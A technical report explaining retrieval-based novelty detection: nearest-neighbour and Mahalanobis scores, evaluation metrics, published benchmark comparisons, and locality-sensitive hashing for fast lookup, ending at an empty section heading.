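# Retrieval-based novelty detection: flagging unfamiliar inputs by their distance to stored examples

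## What a retrieval-based novelty detector does

Retrieval-based novelty detection flags inputs that are unlike the data a machine-learning system was trained on. The detector stores examples of normal inputs and compares each new input with them. If none is close enough, it raises an alarm, and a fallback program or a person takes over. Engineers add such detectors to image classifiers, robots and cars because the networks inside them usually can't reject an input. For example, a classifier with a thousand categories divides all its probability among them, even when the picture fits none of them.

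The display of a Tesla on the same road as a truck carrying unlit traffic lights showed a stream of traffic lights passing through the car. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) described this incident in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* and recreated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, together with billboards that show stop signs. The simulated car stopped in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection or the freeway. Nothing in the car was broken, and Elhafsi and colleagues point out that each detection was arguably correct, since the objects were traffic lights. But the combination of truck and traffic lights was new, and common driving datasets do not separate working lights from lights that a driver should ignore. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) collects other publicly reported failures in which the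 sensors worked but the software misinterpreted a rare scene, such as a truck with a poster of mountains on it.

Researchers can more easily measure how confident a network is in such a mistake in the laboratory. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects from road scenes, most of them vehicles, at random positions and angles, and classified the pictures with Google's Inception-v3. The classifier was right 83% of the time on ordinary views of these objects, but its accuracy for the median object was about 3% across the random poses. One of its wrong labels was "fireboat", with a confidence of 0.98. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that most of the leading vision models of that year were also brittle when objects appeared in unusual poses, though Gemini 1.5 did well.

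### From an input to an alarm

In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues built a monitor for scenes like the one with the truck. It has nearly every part a retrieval-based detector can have.

The detector starts with an encoder, the part of a network that turns an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers representing that input. A good encoder gives similar inputs nearby vectors. Sinha and colleagues tried encoding the camera picture directly with CLIP, a network trained on images with their captions. They also tried having an object detector list what is in the picture and a language model encode the list. Before the robot goes into service, the engineers run the encoder over recordings of normal operation and save the resulting vectors. Each saved vector is called a key, and everything the detector keeps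 about normal inputs is called its store.

Some detectors then convert the feature vector to a hash code, a short string of bits that takes less memory and is faster to look up. Sinha and colleagues did not need this step, because comparing the vectors took negligible time relative to running the networks. Hashing is more useful for a detector with many millions of keys or very little memory.

The lookup finds the keys most similar to the new input. The detector uses these keys to compute a novelty score, which is higher the less the input resembles the store. The simplest score in the robot monitor is the negative of the input's similarity to the closest key. Most of the published results use the five closest keys.

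The detector flags an input as novel if its score is above a threshold. Sinha and colleagues set the threshold using only normal data, by scoring every stored input and taking the 95th percentile of those scores. They left each input out of the store while scoring it, because otherwise it would have matched itself perfectly.

Systems respond to an alarm in different ways. A classifier can refuse to answer. A robot can fall back on a safer plan or call a person. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, add that alarms may also lead engineers to update the data and the model. In the robot monitor, the alarm starts a large language model, which judges whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous. Finding the objects in a picture and encoding the list took about 0.05 seconds on the onboard computer, while a step-by-step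 answer from GPT-4 over the network took 19 seconds on average, so the controller keeps several escape routes open while it waits. Across 500 simulated drone flights with an assumed delay of 1.5 seconds, the drone always reached the landing place that the language model chose. An early alarm alone was not enough, because with the same detector and a controller that began to plan an escape only after the model had answered, the drone succeeded in 15% of flights.

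A recent road incident involved such a handover to a person, although nothing shows that a novelty detector prompted it. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene obscured by heavy smoke, braked hard and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations.

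An alarm means that an input is unfamiliar, not that it is dangerous. In a test with a real drone, Sinha and colleagues put a keyboard on the ground near the landing spot. The stored examples included no keyboard, so the detector correctly raised an alarm. The language model judged the keyboard harmless, and the drone landed as planned.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changing conditions

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the data the developers used to build the system, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Near-OOD inputs still resemble that data, such as a type of road sign missing from the training set. Far-OOD inputs are clearly unlike it, such as the elephant that Elhafsi and colleagues placed in the next lane of a simulated road.

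These definitions refer to the data, which can differ from what the designers intended. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions its makers designed it for, while a rare European sign is within them but may appear in too few training images for the network to have learned it. In the truck scene, every object was familiar by itself, so a detector that encoded one object at a time would probably have found nothing unusual. Whether an input counts as novel therefore depends partly on how much of the scene goes into the feature vector.

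*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several related tasks. Novelty detection treats all normal data as one class, while open-set recognition must also label known inputs correctly. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection resembles open-set recognition but covers a broader range of tasks. Work on anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples in the training data. Researchers often use these terms interchangeably, but abnormal training examples matter for a retrieval-based detector, because storing one makes similar inputs look normal.

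A distribution shift is a change in the distribution of inputs over time, so detecting one requires comparing sets of inputs rather than judging a single input. One truck full of traffic lights is an OOD input, but it is almost no evidence that traffic has changed. Conversely, a shift can occur without any single input being flagged. One of the standard examples that Hodge and colleagues give is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Every night picture could stay under the threshold while the average score gradually rises. A detector that is good at flagging individual OOD inputs may therefore be poor at detecting shifts, and vice versa.

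### The two errors and how researchers count them

A missed novelty is an OOD input that the detector passes as familiar, and a false alarm is an ID input that it flags as novel. The detector flags any input that scores above the threshold, so raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms but increase missed novelties. Suppose there are 20 ID inputs and 5 OOD inputs. Eighteen of the ID inputs have novelty scores below 0.25, and the other two score 0.40 and 0.62. The OOD inputs score 0.30, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

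| Threshold | False alarms among 20 ID inputs | Missed novelties among 5 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 2 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of ID inputs through, so lower is better. Here, 95% is 19 of 20 ID inputs, which puts the threshold at 0.40. One OOD input in five passes at that threshold, so FPR95 is 20%.

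AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher novelty score than a random ID input, and 50% is chance. The example has 5 × 20 = 100 such pairs. The OOD input at 0.30 scores higher than 18 ID inputs, the one at 0.55 scores higher than 19, and the other three score higher than all 20. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 97 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 97%. The detector misses one of the five OOD inputs at the usual threshold, even though its AUROC looks nearly perfect.

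The names of these measures cause confusion because researchers disagree about what a "positive" is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) follows the common OOD convention of counting the ID input as the positive, so a "false positive" is a missed novelty. The FPR in FPR95 is the rate of these errors. Sinha and colleagues count the anomaly as the positive, so their false positive is a false alarm. In research on nearest-neighbour search, a "false negative" is a true neighbour that a fast search failed to find. Missing that neighbour makes a familiar input look more distant than it is, which tends to produce a false alarm. From here on, this report uses "missed novelty" and "false alarm", whose meanings don't change between conventions.

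In the simulated driving test, the CLIP version of the robot monitor missed 14% of the anomalous observations, which included trucks carrying traffic lights, and raised false alarms on 5% of the normal ones. At that false-alarm rate, a monitor that checks 20 observations a second would raise an average of one false alarm per second, though in practice they would come in bunches because successive pictures resemble each other.

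### Detectors that read the classifier's confidence

For a classifier, the main alternative to retrieval needs no stored examples. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) method takes the largest probability and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. The energy method instead uses minus the logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials. This score reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. With three classes, for example, the logits 10, 0, 0 and the logits 2, −8, −8 yield identical probabilities, with the top class above 0.999. Their energies are about −10 and −2, and the higher energy marks the second input as less familiar.

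Methods like MSP require no further training, as *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes in its survey of road-anomaly detectors, and they add almost no computation. But they depend on the classifier's output, which may itself be wrong. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), a comparison of methods on urban driving scenes, concluded that the softmax output of a standard classifier is a bad indicator of anomalies. Confidence still carries some information: in the experiment with strange poses, the median was 0.21 when Inception-v3 was wrong and 0.41 when it was right. But highly confident errors occurred throughout the range of poses, and a confidence threshold misses those.

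Sun and colleagues compared the approaches on one network they had trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Averaged over five collections of OOD images, FPR95 was 57.67% for MSP, 38.02% for energy and 29.15% for the distance to stored feature vectors. The corresponding AUROCs were much closer together, at 90.86%, 93.05% and 94.55%. On two of the five collections, energy missed fewer novel images than retrieval did, in one case 10% against 18%. Sun and colleagues also proposed the retrieval method, so their comparison supports a moderate advantage on average more than a general rule.

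### Where the signal can fail

A retrieval-based detector can fail at the encoder, the hash, the store, or the threshold, and an attacker can target any of these.

If the encoder gives a novel input almost the same feature vector as a normal one, no later step can recover the difference. Sinha and colleagues tested a detector on written scene descriptions for an air taxi. They found that it could mistake the anomaly "swarming flock of birds" for the normal "flying bird" when the store held too few other normal examples for comparison. Hashing can lose a difference that the encoder kept, because two dissimilar inputs may receive the same code (a collision). If the store is incomplete, normal inputs may have nothing to match.

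Salehi and colleagues treat choosing a threshold as a separate difficulty from choosing a distance. A threshold that passes 95% of the stored data can be expected to pass 95% of new inputs only if they resemble that data. When Sinha and colleagues limited the CLIP version's stored examples to pictures from routes that never passed an anomalous object, false alarms on normal scenes rose from 5% to 57%, while missed novelties fell from 14% to 1%. They attribute the false alarms to CLIP's vectors, which mix the look of a street with what is on it, so an ordinary street that the car had not driven before counted as new. Differences in appearance did not affect the version that encoded a list of objects, at least when the list was correct.

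## Scoring an input by its distance to stored features

The detector that Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022 compares feature vectors without hashing them, and researchers still routinely use it as a baseline for newer methods. It uses an already trained classifier as its encoder and takes the feature vector from the penultimate layer, just before the logits.

### The distance to the k-th nearest key

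Before saving a training image's feature vector as a key, engineers divide it by its length. Every key then has length 1, so the keys differ only in direction. For a new input x, the detector does the following:

1. It computes the feature vector φ(x) and divides it by its length, which gives z = φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖.
2. It measures the Euclidean distance from z to every key.
3. It sorts these distances and takes the k-th smallest, r_k, as the novelty score.
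4. It flags the input if r_k is above the threshold.

As in the robot monitor, ID data alone determine the threshold, which usually lets 95% of ID inputs through.

For vectors u and v of length 1, the distance d depends only on the angle θ between them: ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so d = 2 sin(θ/2). Vectors 20 degrees apart are at a distance of 0.35, vectors 60 degrees apart at 1.00, and perpendicular vectors at 1.41. If k is 3 and the three keys nearest to an input are 10, 15 and 20 degrees away, the novelty score is the distance to the third key, 0.35.

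*Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) treats cosine distance as equivalent to Euclidean distance on normalised features. The two rank inputs identically when the score is the distance to the k-th neighbour. Their rankings can differ slightly when a detector averages over several neighbours, because Euclidean distance does not grow in proportion to cosine distance. Sun and colleagues also tested the average and found it performed about as well as the k-th distance.

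### The Mahalanobis detector

An older kind of distance-based detector keeps a statistical summary of the training data instead of individual examples. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The covariance matrix records how widely the features spread around their class means, and in which directions. With the sign turned so that higher means more novel, the score of an input with feature vector f is

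M(f) = min over c of (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose the features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, with no correlation between them. An input 2 units from the mean along the first axis scores 4/4 = 1, while one 2 units away along the second scores 4/0.25 = 16.

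The summary takes much less memory than the stored keys. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, produces 2,048 features per image. For a thousand classes, the means and the covariance matrix come to about 6 million numbers, or 25 megabytes at four bytes each. A million keys of the same length take about 8 gigabytes.

The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same spread and orientation for every class. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that if the features did follow such Gaussians, the class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. The converse is not true, since a softmax classifier can be accurate on features that are not Gaussian. Sun and colleagues statistically tested the features of each class for normality and rejected the assumption.

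If a class contains both daytime and night-time pictures, its features might form two separate clouds, with the class mean in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis detector gives an input at that mean the lowest possible score, although no training image looks like it. A nearest-neighbour detector flags the input because no key is nearby. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) describes this ability to follow fine structure as the attraction of nearest-neighbour methods.

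A detector can work well even when its assumptions are wrong. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that a version that ignores the classes altogether performs about as well as the original, so modeling each class accurately can't be the main reason the original works. A numerical problem also arises when some combination of features doesn't vary at all in the training data, because Σ then has no inverse. *Igeood* (2022) notes that this happens often and that implementations then use a pseudo-inverse, a substitute that exists for any matrix.

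### What Sun and colleagues found in 2022

The largest test used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million training photographs in a thousand classes. Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on it in two ways and computed both kinds of distance on each trained network. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct labels, while supervised contrastive training also pulls the feature vectors of same-class images together, which makes each class more compact. The OOD images came from four other collections whose categories do not overlap with ImageNet's. The table gives FPR95, and the rows in each pair differ only in the detector. SSD+ applies the Mahalanobis distance to contrastively trained features.

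| Training and detector | iNaturalist (fine-grained images) | SUN (scenes) | Places (scenes) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Mahalanobis | 97.00% | 98.50% | 98.40% | 55.80% | 87.43% |
| Ordinary, nearest neighbour | 59.77% | 68.88% | 78.15% | 10.90% | 54.68% |
| Contrastive, SSD+ | 57.16% | 78.23% | 81.19% | 36.37% | 63.24% |
| Contrastive, nearest neighbour | 30.18% | 48.99% | 59.15% | 15.55% | 38.47% |

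(The four figures in the second row actually average 54.43%, slightly less than the average in the paper.)

Nearest neighbours did better in every one of these comparisons, by 25 points on average with contrastive training. But the results depend heavily on what the novel images show. The best detector missed 15.55% of the textures and 59.15% of the Places scenes, so its average miss rate of 38.47% is a poor guide to either.

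The advantage of nearest neighbours over confidence-based detectors was much smaller on the ordinarily trained network. ODIN, which sharpens the softmax signal by slightly altering the input, had an FPR95 of 56.48%, against 54.68% for nearest neighbours. The energy score had a worse FPR95, at 58.41%, but a better AUROC, at 86.17% against 84.37% for nearest neighbours. Sun and colleagues report an 18-point gain over the best baseline, but they compare their detector on the contrastively trained network with ODIN on the ordinary one, so part of the gain comes from the training.

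On CIFAR-10, the small ten-class collection, the contrastively trained version had an average FPR95 of 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for SSD+. With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis detector had the worse average, 37.94% against 29.15%, but it missed fewer images on three of the five OOD collections. It did much worse on the other two, including Places, where it missed 83.50% of the images.

A harder test took its novel images from CIFAR-100, which also contains small photographs of everyday things, but in a hundred other classes. The nearest-neighbour detector missed 38.83% of these near-OOD images and SSD+ missed 45.50%, despite contrastive training and an almost ideal average on the usual test sets.

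### Length, neighbours and the size of the store

Dividing each feature vector by its length lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 61.05 points. Without this step, the detector missed nearly all OOD images. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to the fact that ID images tended to produce longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. If an ID input and a key are both 30 units long and 20 degrees apart, while an OOD input and a key are both 5 units long and 60 degrees apart, the distances are 10.4 and 5 units, so the OOD input seems more familiar. After normalisation the distances are 0.35 and 1.00, so the OOD input is correctly ranked as less familiar.

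Normalisation discards a feature vector's length, which may indicate novelty, depending on the network. In *MOOD* (2026), a comparison of detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials, length alone gave a mean AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance.

The choice of k balances two errors. With k = 1, a single odd key, such as a mislabelled or corrupted training image, can make a novel input look familiar. A large k can cause false alarms on rare but normal inputs. If the store holds three pictures of a rare road sign and k is 5, the fifth-nearest key to another picture of that sign must show something else. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

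Storing a random 1% of the keys saves memory and worked nearly as well as storing all of them, with k reduced in the same proportion, from 1,000 to 10. FPR95 was 39.18% instead of 38.47% with contrastive training, and 54.32% instead of 54.68% with ordinary training. The thousandth-nearest of a million keys and the tenth-nearest of ten thousand both mark the radius that contains about a thousandth of the normal data, so the two scores estimate the same quantity. The smaller sample makes the count of keys within a given radius noisier, but this barely changes the estimated distance, because in a space with many dimensions a small increase in radius takes in many more keys.

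Scoring an image, including the network's own computation, took 10.47 milliseconds with the full store and 7.04 with 1% of the keys, the same as MSP, which does no search. Thinning the store at random may remove all the keys for a rare kind of normal input, a problem that these averages can hide. The other way to save time is approximate search by hashing, which does not require discarding keys.

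### When distance is the best possible score

Sun and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as an ideal classifier would with the same estimates. The argument starts from Bayes' rule. Let ε be the share of OOD inputs among everything the system meets, and let p_in(z) and p_out(z) be the densities of ID and OOD feature vectors at the point z. The probability that an input at z is ID is

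P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)].

An ideal detector passes the input when this probability is at least a chosen level β. Applying this rule requires both densities.

The store supplies an estimate of the first. Of the n keys, k lie within distance r_k of z. On the surface of a sphere in m dimensions, a small patch of that radius has an area of about c·r_k^(m−1), where c is a constant. Dividing the share of keys in the patch by its area gives

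p_in(z) ≈ k / (c·n·r_k^(m−1)).

A large r_k therefore means that normal data are rare around z.

Nothing in the store says anything about p_out, so Sun and colleagues have to assume it. They suppose that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the regions where ID data are rare and never occur elsewhere. In those regions p_out equals a constant, c₀. The only quantity in Bayes' rule that still varies from input to input is r_k, and P(ID | z) falls as r_k rises. Passing the input when P(ID | z) ≥ β is then the same as passing it when

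r_k ≤ [(1 − β)(1 − ε)k / (β·ε·c·n·c₀)]^(1/(m−1)).

The right-hand side is the same for every input, so it is a threshold.

The proof concerns estimated densities, which may be far from the true ones. Sun and colleagues cite a bound on the estimation error with two terms, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) and 1/√k. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, k/n is about 1/1,000 and m is 2,048, so the first term is about 0.997. The bound would give much assurance only if this term were close to zero. The estimate may still be good if the features vary in far fewer than 2,048 directions, but the theorem does not establish that.

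The even-spread assumption is the more serious limitation. Suppose that 10% of inputs are OOD and that p_in is 0.5 at some point. If p_out is 0.1 at that point, an input there is ID with probability 0.45/0.46, or 98%. If novel inputs cluster there and p_out is 10, the probability drops to 0.45/1.45, or 31%. The detector makes the same decision in both cases because the keys, and therefore r_k, are unchanged.

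Near-OOD inputs, such as the CIFAR-100 photographs, violate the assumption in this way because they cluster around the normal data they resemble. A new object that a fleet of cars encounters every day also violates it, because it produces many OOD inputs in one small region. An attacker can violate it too, by deliberately choosing inputs that have close neighbours in the store.

In other cases the encoder removes the difference before the detector measures distance. Training a classifier does little to preserve features that don't help separate its classes, even if those features would reveal a novel input. In a related result, *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that ID and OOD inputs have nearly the same distribution of nearest-neighbour scores if they have nearly the same distribution along the directions that separate the classes and both vary little in all other directions.

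### Changing the stored features

Several later methods keep the nearest-neighbour search but alter the features. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that some keys have extreme values that put them closer to near-OOD inputs than to typical ID inputs. For each feature, they compute the mean over the store and use a percentile of the deviations from that mean as a limit. They move any stored value that deviates by more than the limit back to the limit. With a mean of 0.4 and a limit of 0.3, a stored value of 1.1 becomes 0.7.

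Clipping the keys lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR95 on iNaturalist by 5.65 points, from 30.40%, in the ImageNet experiments. The clipping is done once, before use, and added less than five seconds to a run of more than four minutes over five test collections. If the limit is too tight, clipping removes useful differences between keys. It could also worsen results for rare normal inputs by moving their own keys away from them, although Liu and colleagues did not measure this.

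Their headline result of 25.29% on ImageNet comes instead from adding the clipping to NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's confidence and scored 27.88% by itself. The plain nearest-neighbour detector scored 38.88% in the same comparison but did better on Textures, at 15.57% against 20.43%. Using confidence seems to make novel images easier to detect when they resemble the training data and harder to detect when they plainly do not.

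Gains from clipping can depend heavily on the set-up. Sun and colleagues combined their detector with ReAct, an earlier form of clipping that cuts off unusually high activations inside the network, and FPR95 on ImageNet fell from 38.47% to 26.45%. When Liu and colleagues tried the same pairing, the average FPR95 over the same four collections was 39.11% with ReAct and 39.45% without it.

### Repairing the Mahalanobis detector

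The largest change since 2022 has been in the parametric method. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the length of feature vectors varies much more, both between and within classes, than a shared Gaussian shape allows. In the affected networks, an input with a short feature vector got a low novelty score whether it was familiar or not. Even pictures of a single colour could pass as familiar, because they barely activate the network. The fix, which Sun and colleagues had already used for nearest neighbours, is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances as usual.

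Müller and Hein tested detectors on 17 kinds of synthetic image that should be easy to recognise as novel. They counted a detector as failing a test if its FPR95 was 10% or more. The original Mahalanobis detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on three networks, and the normalised one failed none.

Müller and Hein also compared detectors on 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD collections. Average FPR95 was 42.5% for the original Mahalanobis detector, 34.9% with normalisation and 48.9% for nearest neighbours, almost the same as the 49.0% they got using the classifier's largest logit. They write that their method beats nearest neighbours in every case they considered, but their CIFAR-100 results include one small exception, a network on which nearest neighbours scored 74.44% and the normalised Mahalanobis detector 74.51%.

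These results reverse the ranking of 2022, but normalisation explains only part of the reversal. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50, normalisation cut the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, just below nearest neighbours at 47.0%. But according to Müller and Hein, SSD+ had already used normalised features, and it still did worse than nearest neighbours by 25 points in the earlier study. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, even the original Mahalanobis detector beat nearest neighbours, at 49.5% against 67.8%, and normalisation made it slightly worse. Differences in network training and test collections probably account for much of the rest.

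### Vendi Novelty Scores

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure novelty by how much adding the new input to a class would increase the class's diversity. They start from the Vendi score, a measure of the diversity of a set. For a class with N normalised feature vectors, let ρ be the average of hhᵀ over its vectors h. The eigenvalues of ρ add up to 1 and describe how the class spreads over different directions. The version of the Vendi score used here is 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. It equals 1 if all the vectors lie along one line and increases as they spread out.

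The novelty of an input with respect to the class is the change in the logarithm of this score when the input is added. Pasarkar and Dieng keep only the largest eigenvalue λ and its direction u, because the other eigenvalues are much smaller. Multiplied by N to cancel the effect of class size, the change is then approximately

2 − 2 cos²θ / λ,

where θ is the angle between the input and u. With λ = 0.8, an input 20 degrees from the main direction scores −0.21, which means that it would make the class slightly less varied. At 60 degrees the score is 1.38, and at 90 degrees it is 2. So the method still measures angles, but to one direction per class instead of to individual keys, and it needs no search.

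The final score is a sum over the classes with the highest predicted probabilities, weighted by those probabilities, so it combines distance with the classifier's confidence. In some settings the detector also subtracts a similar score for the whole training set. Without the weighting, average AUROC fell from 89.26% to 84.98% on ResNet-50, but by only 0.2 points on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Like the detector of Sun and colleagues, the method works with 1% of the training data. Its average AUROC was 88.96% with that subset and 88.59% with all the data, a difference within the margin of error.

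Pasarkar and Dieng compared it with nearest neighbours and with a relative form of the normalised Mahalanobis detector, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. The average FPR95 figures were:

| Training data and network | Nearest neighbour | Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 27.52% | 28.53% | 26.90% |
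| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.18% | 53.82% | 52.55% |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | 51.57% | 43.52% | 39.16% |

The paper also gives ImageNet results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but its nearest-neighbour figures for these two very different networks are identical to the second decimal. This is probably a copying error, and it also affects the published nearest-neighbour average of 53.32%. The three methods perform similarly on the two CIFAR collections and very differently on ImageNet, although the Vendi score is not always the best there either. On ResNet-50 its FPR95 was 36.54%, compared with 28.45% for AdaScale, which rescales the activations inside the network.

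### The newest comparisons

Recent results from other researchers also favour the normalised Mahalanobis detector over plain nearest neighbours. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) includes four settings in which both were tested on the same five OOD collections. Nearest neighbours had average FPR95 values of 45.57%, 59.48%, 84.26% and 67.96%, compared with 34.00%, 50.65%, 80.11% and 60.22% for the Mahalanobis detector. Textures remained a partial exception, since in the second setting nearest neighbours missed 44.18% of them and the Mahalanobis detector missed 56.83%.

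Results still vary as much between test collections as they did in 2022. In the first of those settings, the Mahalanobis detector missed 4.75% of the iNaturalist images but 66.40% of those in SSB-hard, a collection of near-OOD images. Researchers also disagree on which collections are near-OOD. Liu and colleagues include iNaturalist, while Pasarkar and Dieng list it as far-OOD.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, which removes one source of differences that make OOD images easy to detect. It tests 21 detectors on eight networks trained or adapted with ImageNet's labels. The best combination, a relative Mahalanobis detector with normalised features on the large vision model DINOv3-7B, still missed 64.4% of the OOD images. For ResNet-50, the best detector missed 80.2%. A Mahalanobis-type detector came first on six of the eight networks, but it led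 the runner-up by only 2.8 points on DINOv3-7B and 2.1 on ResNet-50.

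## How hashing replaces the search for neighbours

An exact search for the nearest keys usually compares the new input with every key in the store. For the 8-gigabyte store of a million ResNet-50 keys, this takes about 2 billion multiplications per input. Tree-shaped indexes can rule out most keys early when the vectors have few dimensions. In high dimensions, however, an exact search often has to scan the whole store, as Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler note in *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space* (2024).

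Comparing an input with every stored key can be fast enough. Sun and colleagues did this in their experiments with IndexFlatL2, an index from the search library Faiss, and on ImageNet the search took only about 3.4 of the 10.47 milliseconds per image. They point out that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of images. But the time and memory needed for exact search grow in proportion to the number of keys. A hundred million keys would require about a quarter of a second per image on the same hardware, and 800 gigabytes of memory. Hashing can reduce the search time or the memory, though not always both at once.

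### Locality-sensitive hashing

An ordinary hash function sends even two almost identical inputs to unrelated values. Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) uses random functions that give similar inputs the same value more often than dissimilar ones. Formally, a family of hash functions is (r, cr, p₁, p₂)-sensitive, with c > 1 and p₁ > p₂, if a function h drawn at random from it meets two conditions for every pair of points x and y:

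- If x and y are at most r apart, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p₁.
- If x and y are at least cr apart, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ p₂.

The probability is over the random choice of the hash function h, not over the data, so the conditions hold for novel inputs as well as normal ones.

The usual hash function for feature vectors is the signed random projection. *Arrays of (locality-sensitive) Count Estimators (ACE)* (Luo and Shrivastava, 2017) defines it as h(x) = sign(w·x), where the components of w are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. The vector w defines a hyperplane through the origin, and the hash is a single bit that records which side of the hyperplane x is on.

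The collision probability follows from a picture in two dimensions. Two vectors x and y at an angle θ span a plane, and only the part of w inside that plane affects their two signs. A normal distribution favours no direction, so this part of w points in a uniformly random direction. The hyperplane meets the plane in a line through the origin, and x and y get different bits exactly when the line passes between them. The line can have any orientation over a range of π (180 degrees), and it passes between the vectors for a share θ/π of them. Therefore

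Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = 1 − θ/π.

For vectors 20 degrees apart the probability is 0.889, for 60 degrees it is 0.667, and for perpendicular vectors it is 0.5.

### Joining bits and repeating tables

A single bit barely narrows a search, because half of all perpendicular keys share the input's bit. Engineers therefore join K independent bits into one hash value, and each value labels a bucket in a table of keys. Two vectors land in the same bucket only if all K bits agree, which happens with probability p^K, where p = 1 − θ/π. Requiring all K bits to agree removes most chance collisions but also misses near keys. With K = 15, a key 20 degrees away shares the input's bucket with probability 0.171.

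The remedy is to build L tables, each with its own K hyperplanes, and to look in all of them. The probability that a key shares the input's bucket in at least one table is

1 − (1 − p^K)^L.

With K = 15 and L = 50, the lookup is now almost certain to find a key 20 degrees away, missing it in only about one of every 12,000 draws of the hash functions. The table also shows this probability for other settings, and its last column gives the angle at which the lookup has an even chance of finding a key.

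| K | L | Key at 20° | Key at 60° | Key at 90° | Even chance at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 0.171 | 0.0023 | 0.00003 | 8° |
| 15 | 10 | 0.846 | 0.023 | 0.0003 | 30° |
| 15 | 50 | 0.9999 | 0.108 | 0.0015 | 45° |
| 15 | 200 | above 0.9999 | 0.367 | 0.0061 | 57° |
| 10 | 50 | above 0.9999 | 0.583 | 0.048 | 63° |
| 20 | 50 | 0.993 | 0.015 | 0.00005 | 35° |

With the first setting mentioned, a detector that counted any shared bucket as a sign of familiarity would therefore have its boundary near 45 degrees. Using more bits per hash reduces this angle, and using more tables increases it. The boundary is soft, since a key at 40 degrees is retrieved with probability 0.69 and one at 50 degrees with probability 0.32.

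These figures are for one key, but a store has many. If a million keys were all perpendicular to a novel input, about 1,500 of them would still share a bucket with it in at least one of the 50 tables. In a large store, a collision alone is therefore very weak evidence that an input is familiar.

In the standard construction, which Kapralov and colleagues describe, K grows with the number of keys n so that a far key collides in any one table with probability at most 1/n. The number of tables, L, is a multiple of n^ρ, where ρ = log(1/p₁)/log(1/p₂). If "near" means 20 degrees and "far" means 60, ρ is 0.29. For a million keys, this gives K = 35. If L is five times n^ρ, or 277 tables, the lookup finds a key at 20 degrees with a probability of about 99%. Even if every key were 60 degrees away, the lookup would return only about 190 by chance.

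Computing the hash bits takes about 20 million multiplications, 1% of what the full scan needs. Luo and Shrivastava point to faster methods that compute m bits from a vector of d numbers in roughly d log d + m steps instead of dm. Because ρ is below 1, the work grows more slowly than the store, so ten times as many keys need only about twice as many tables.

### The lookup and its errors

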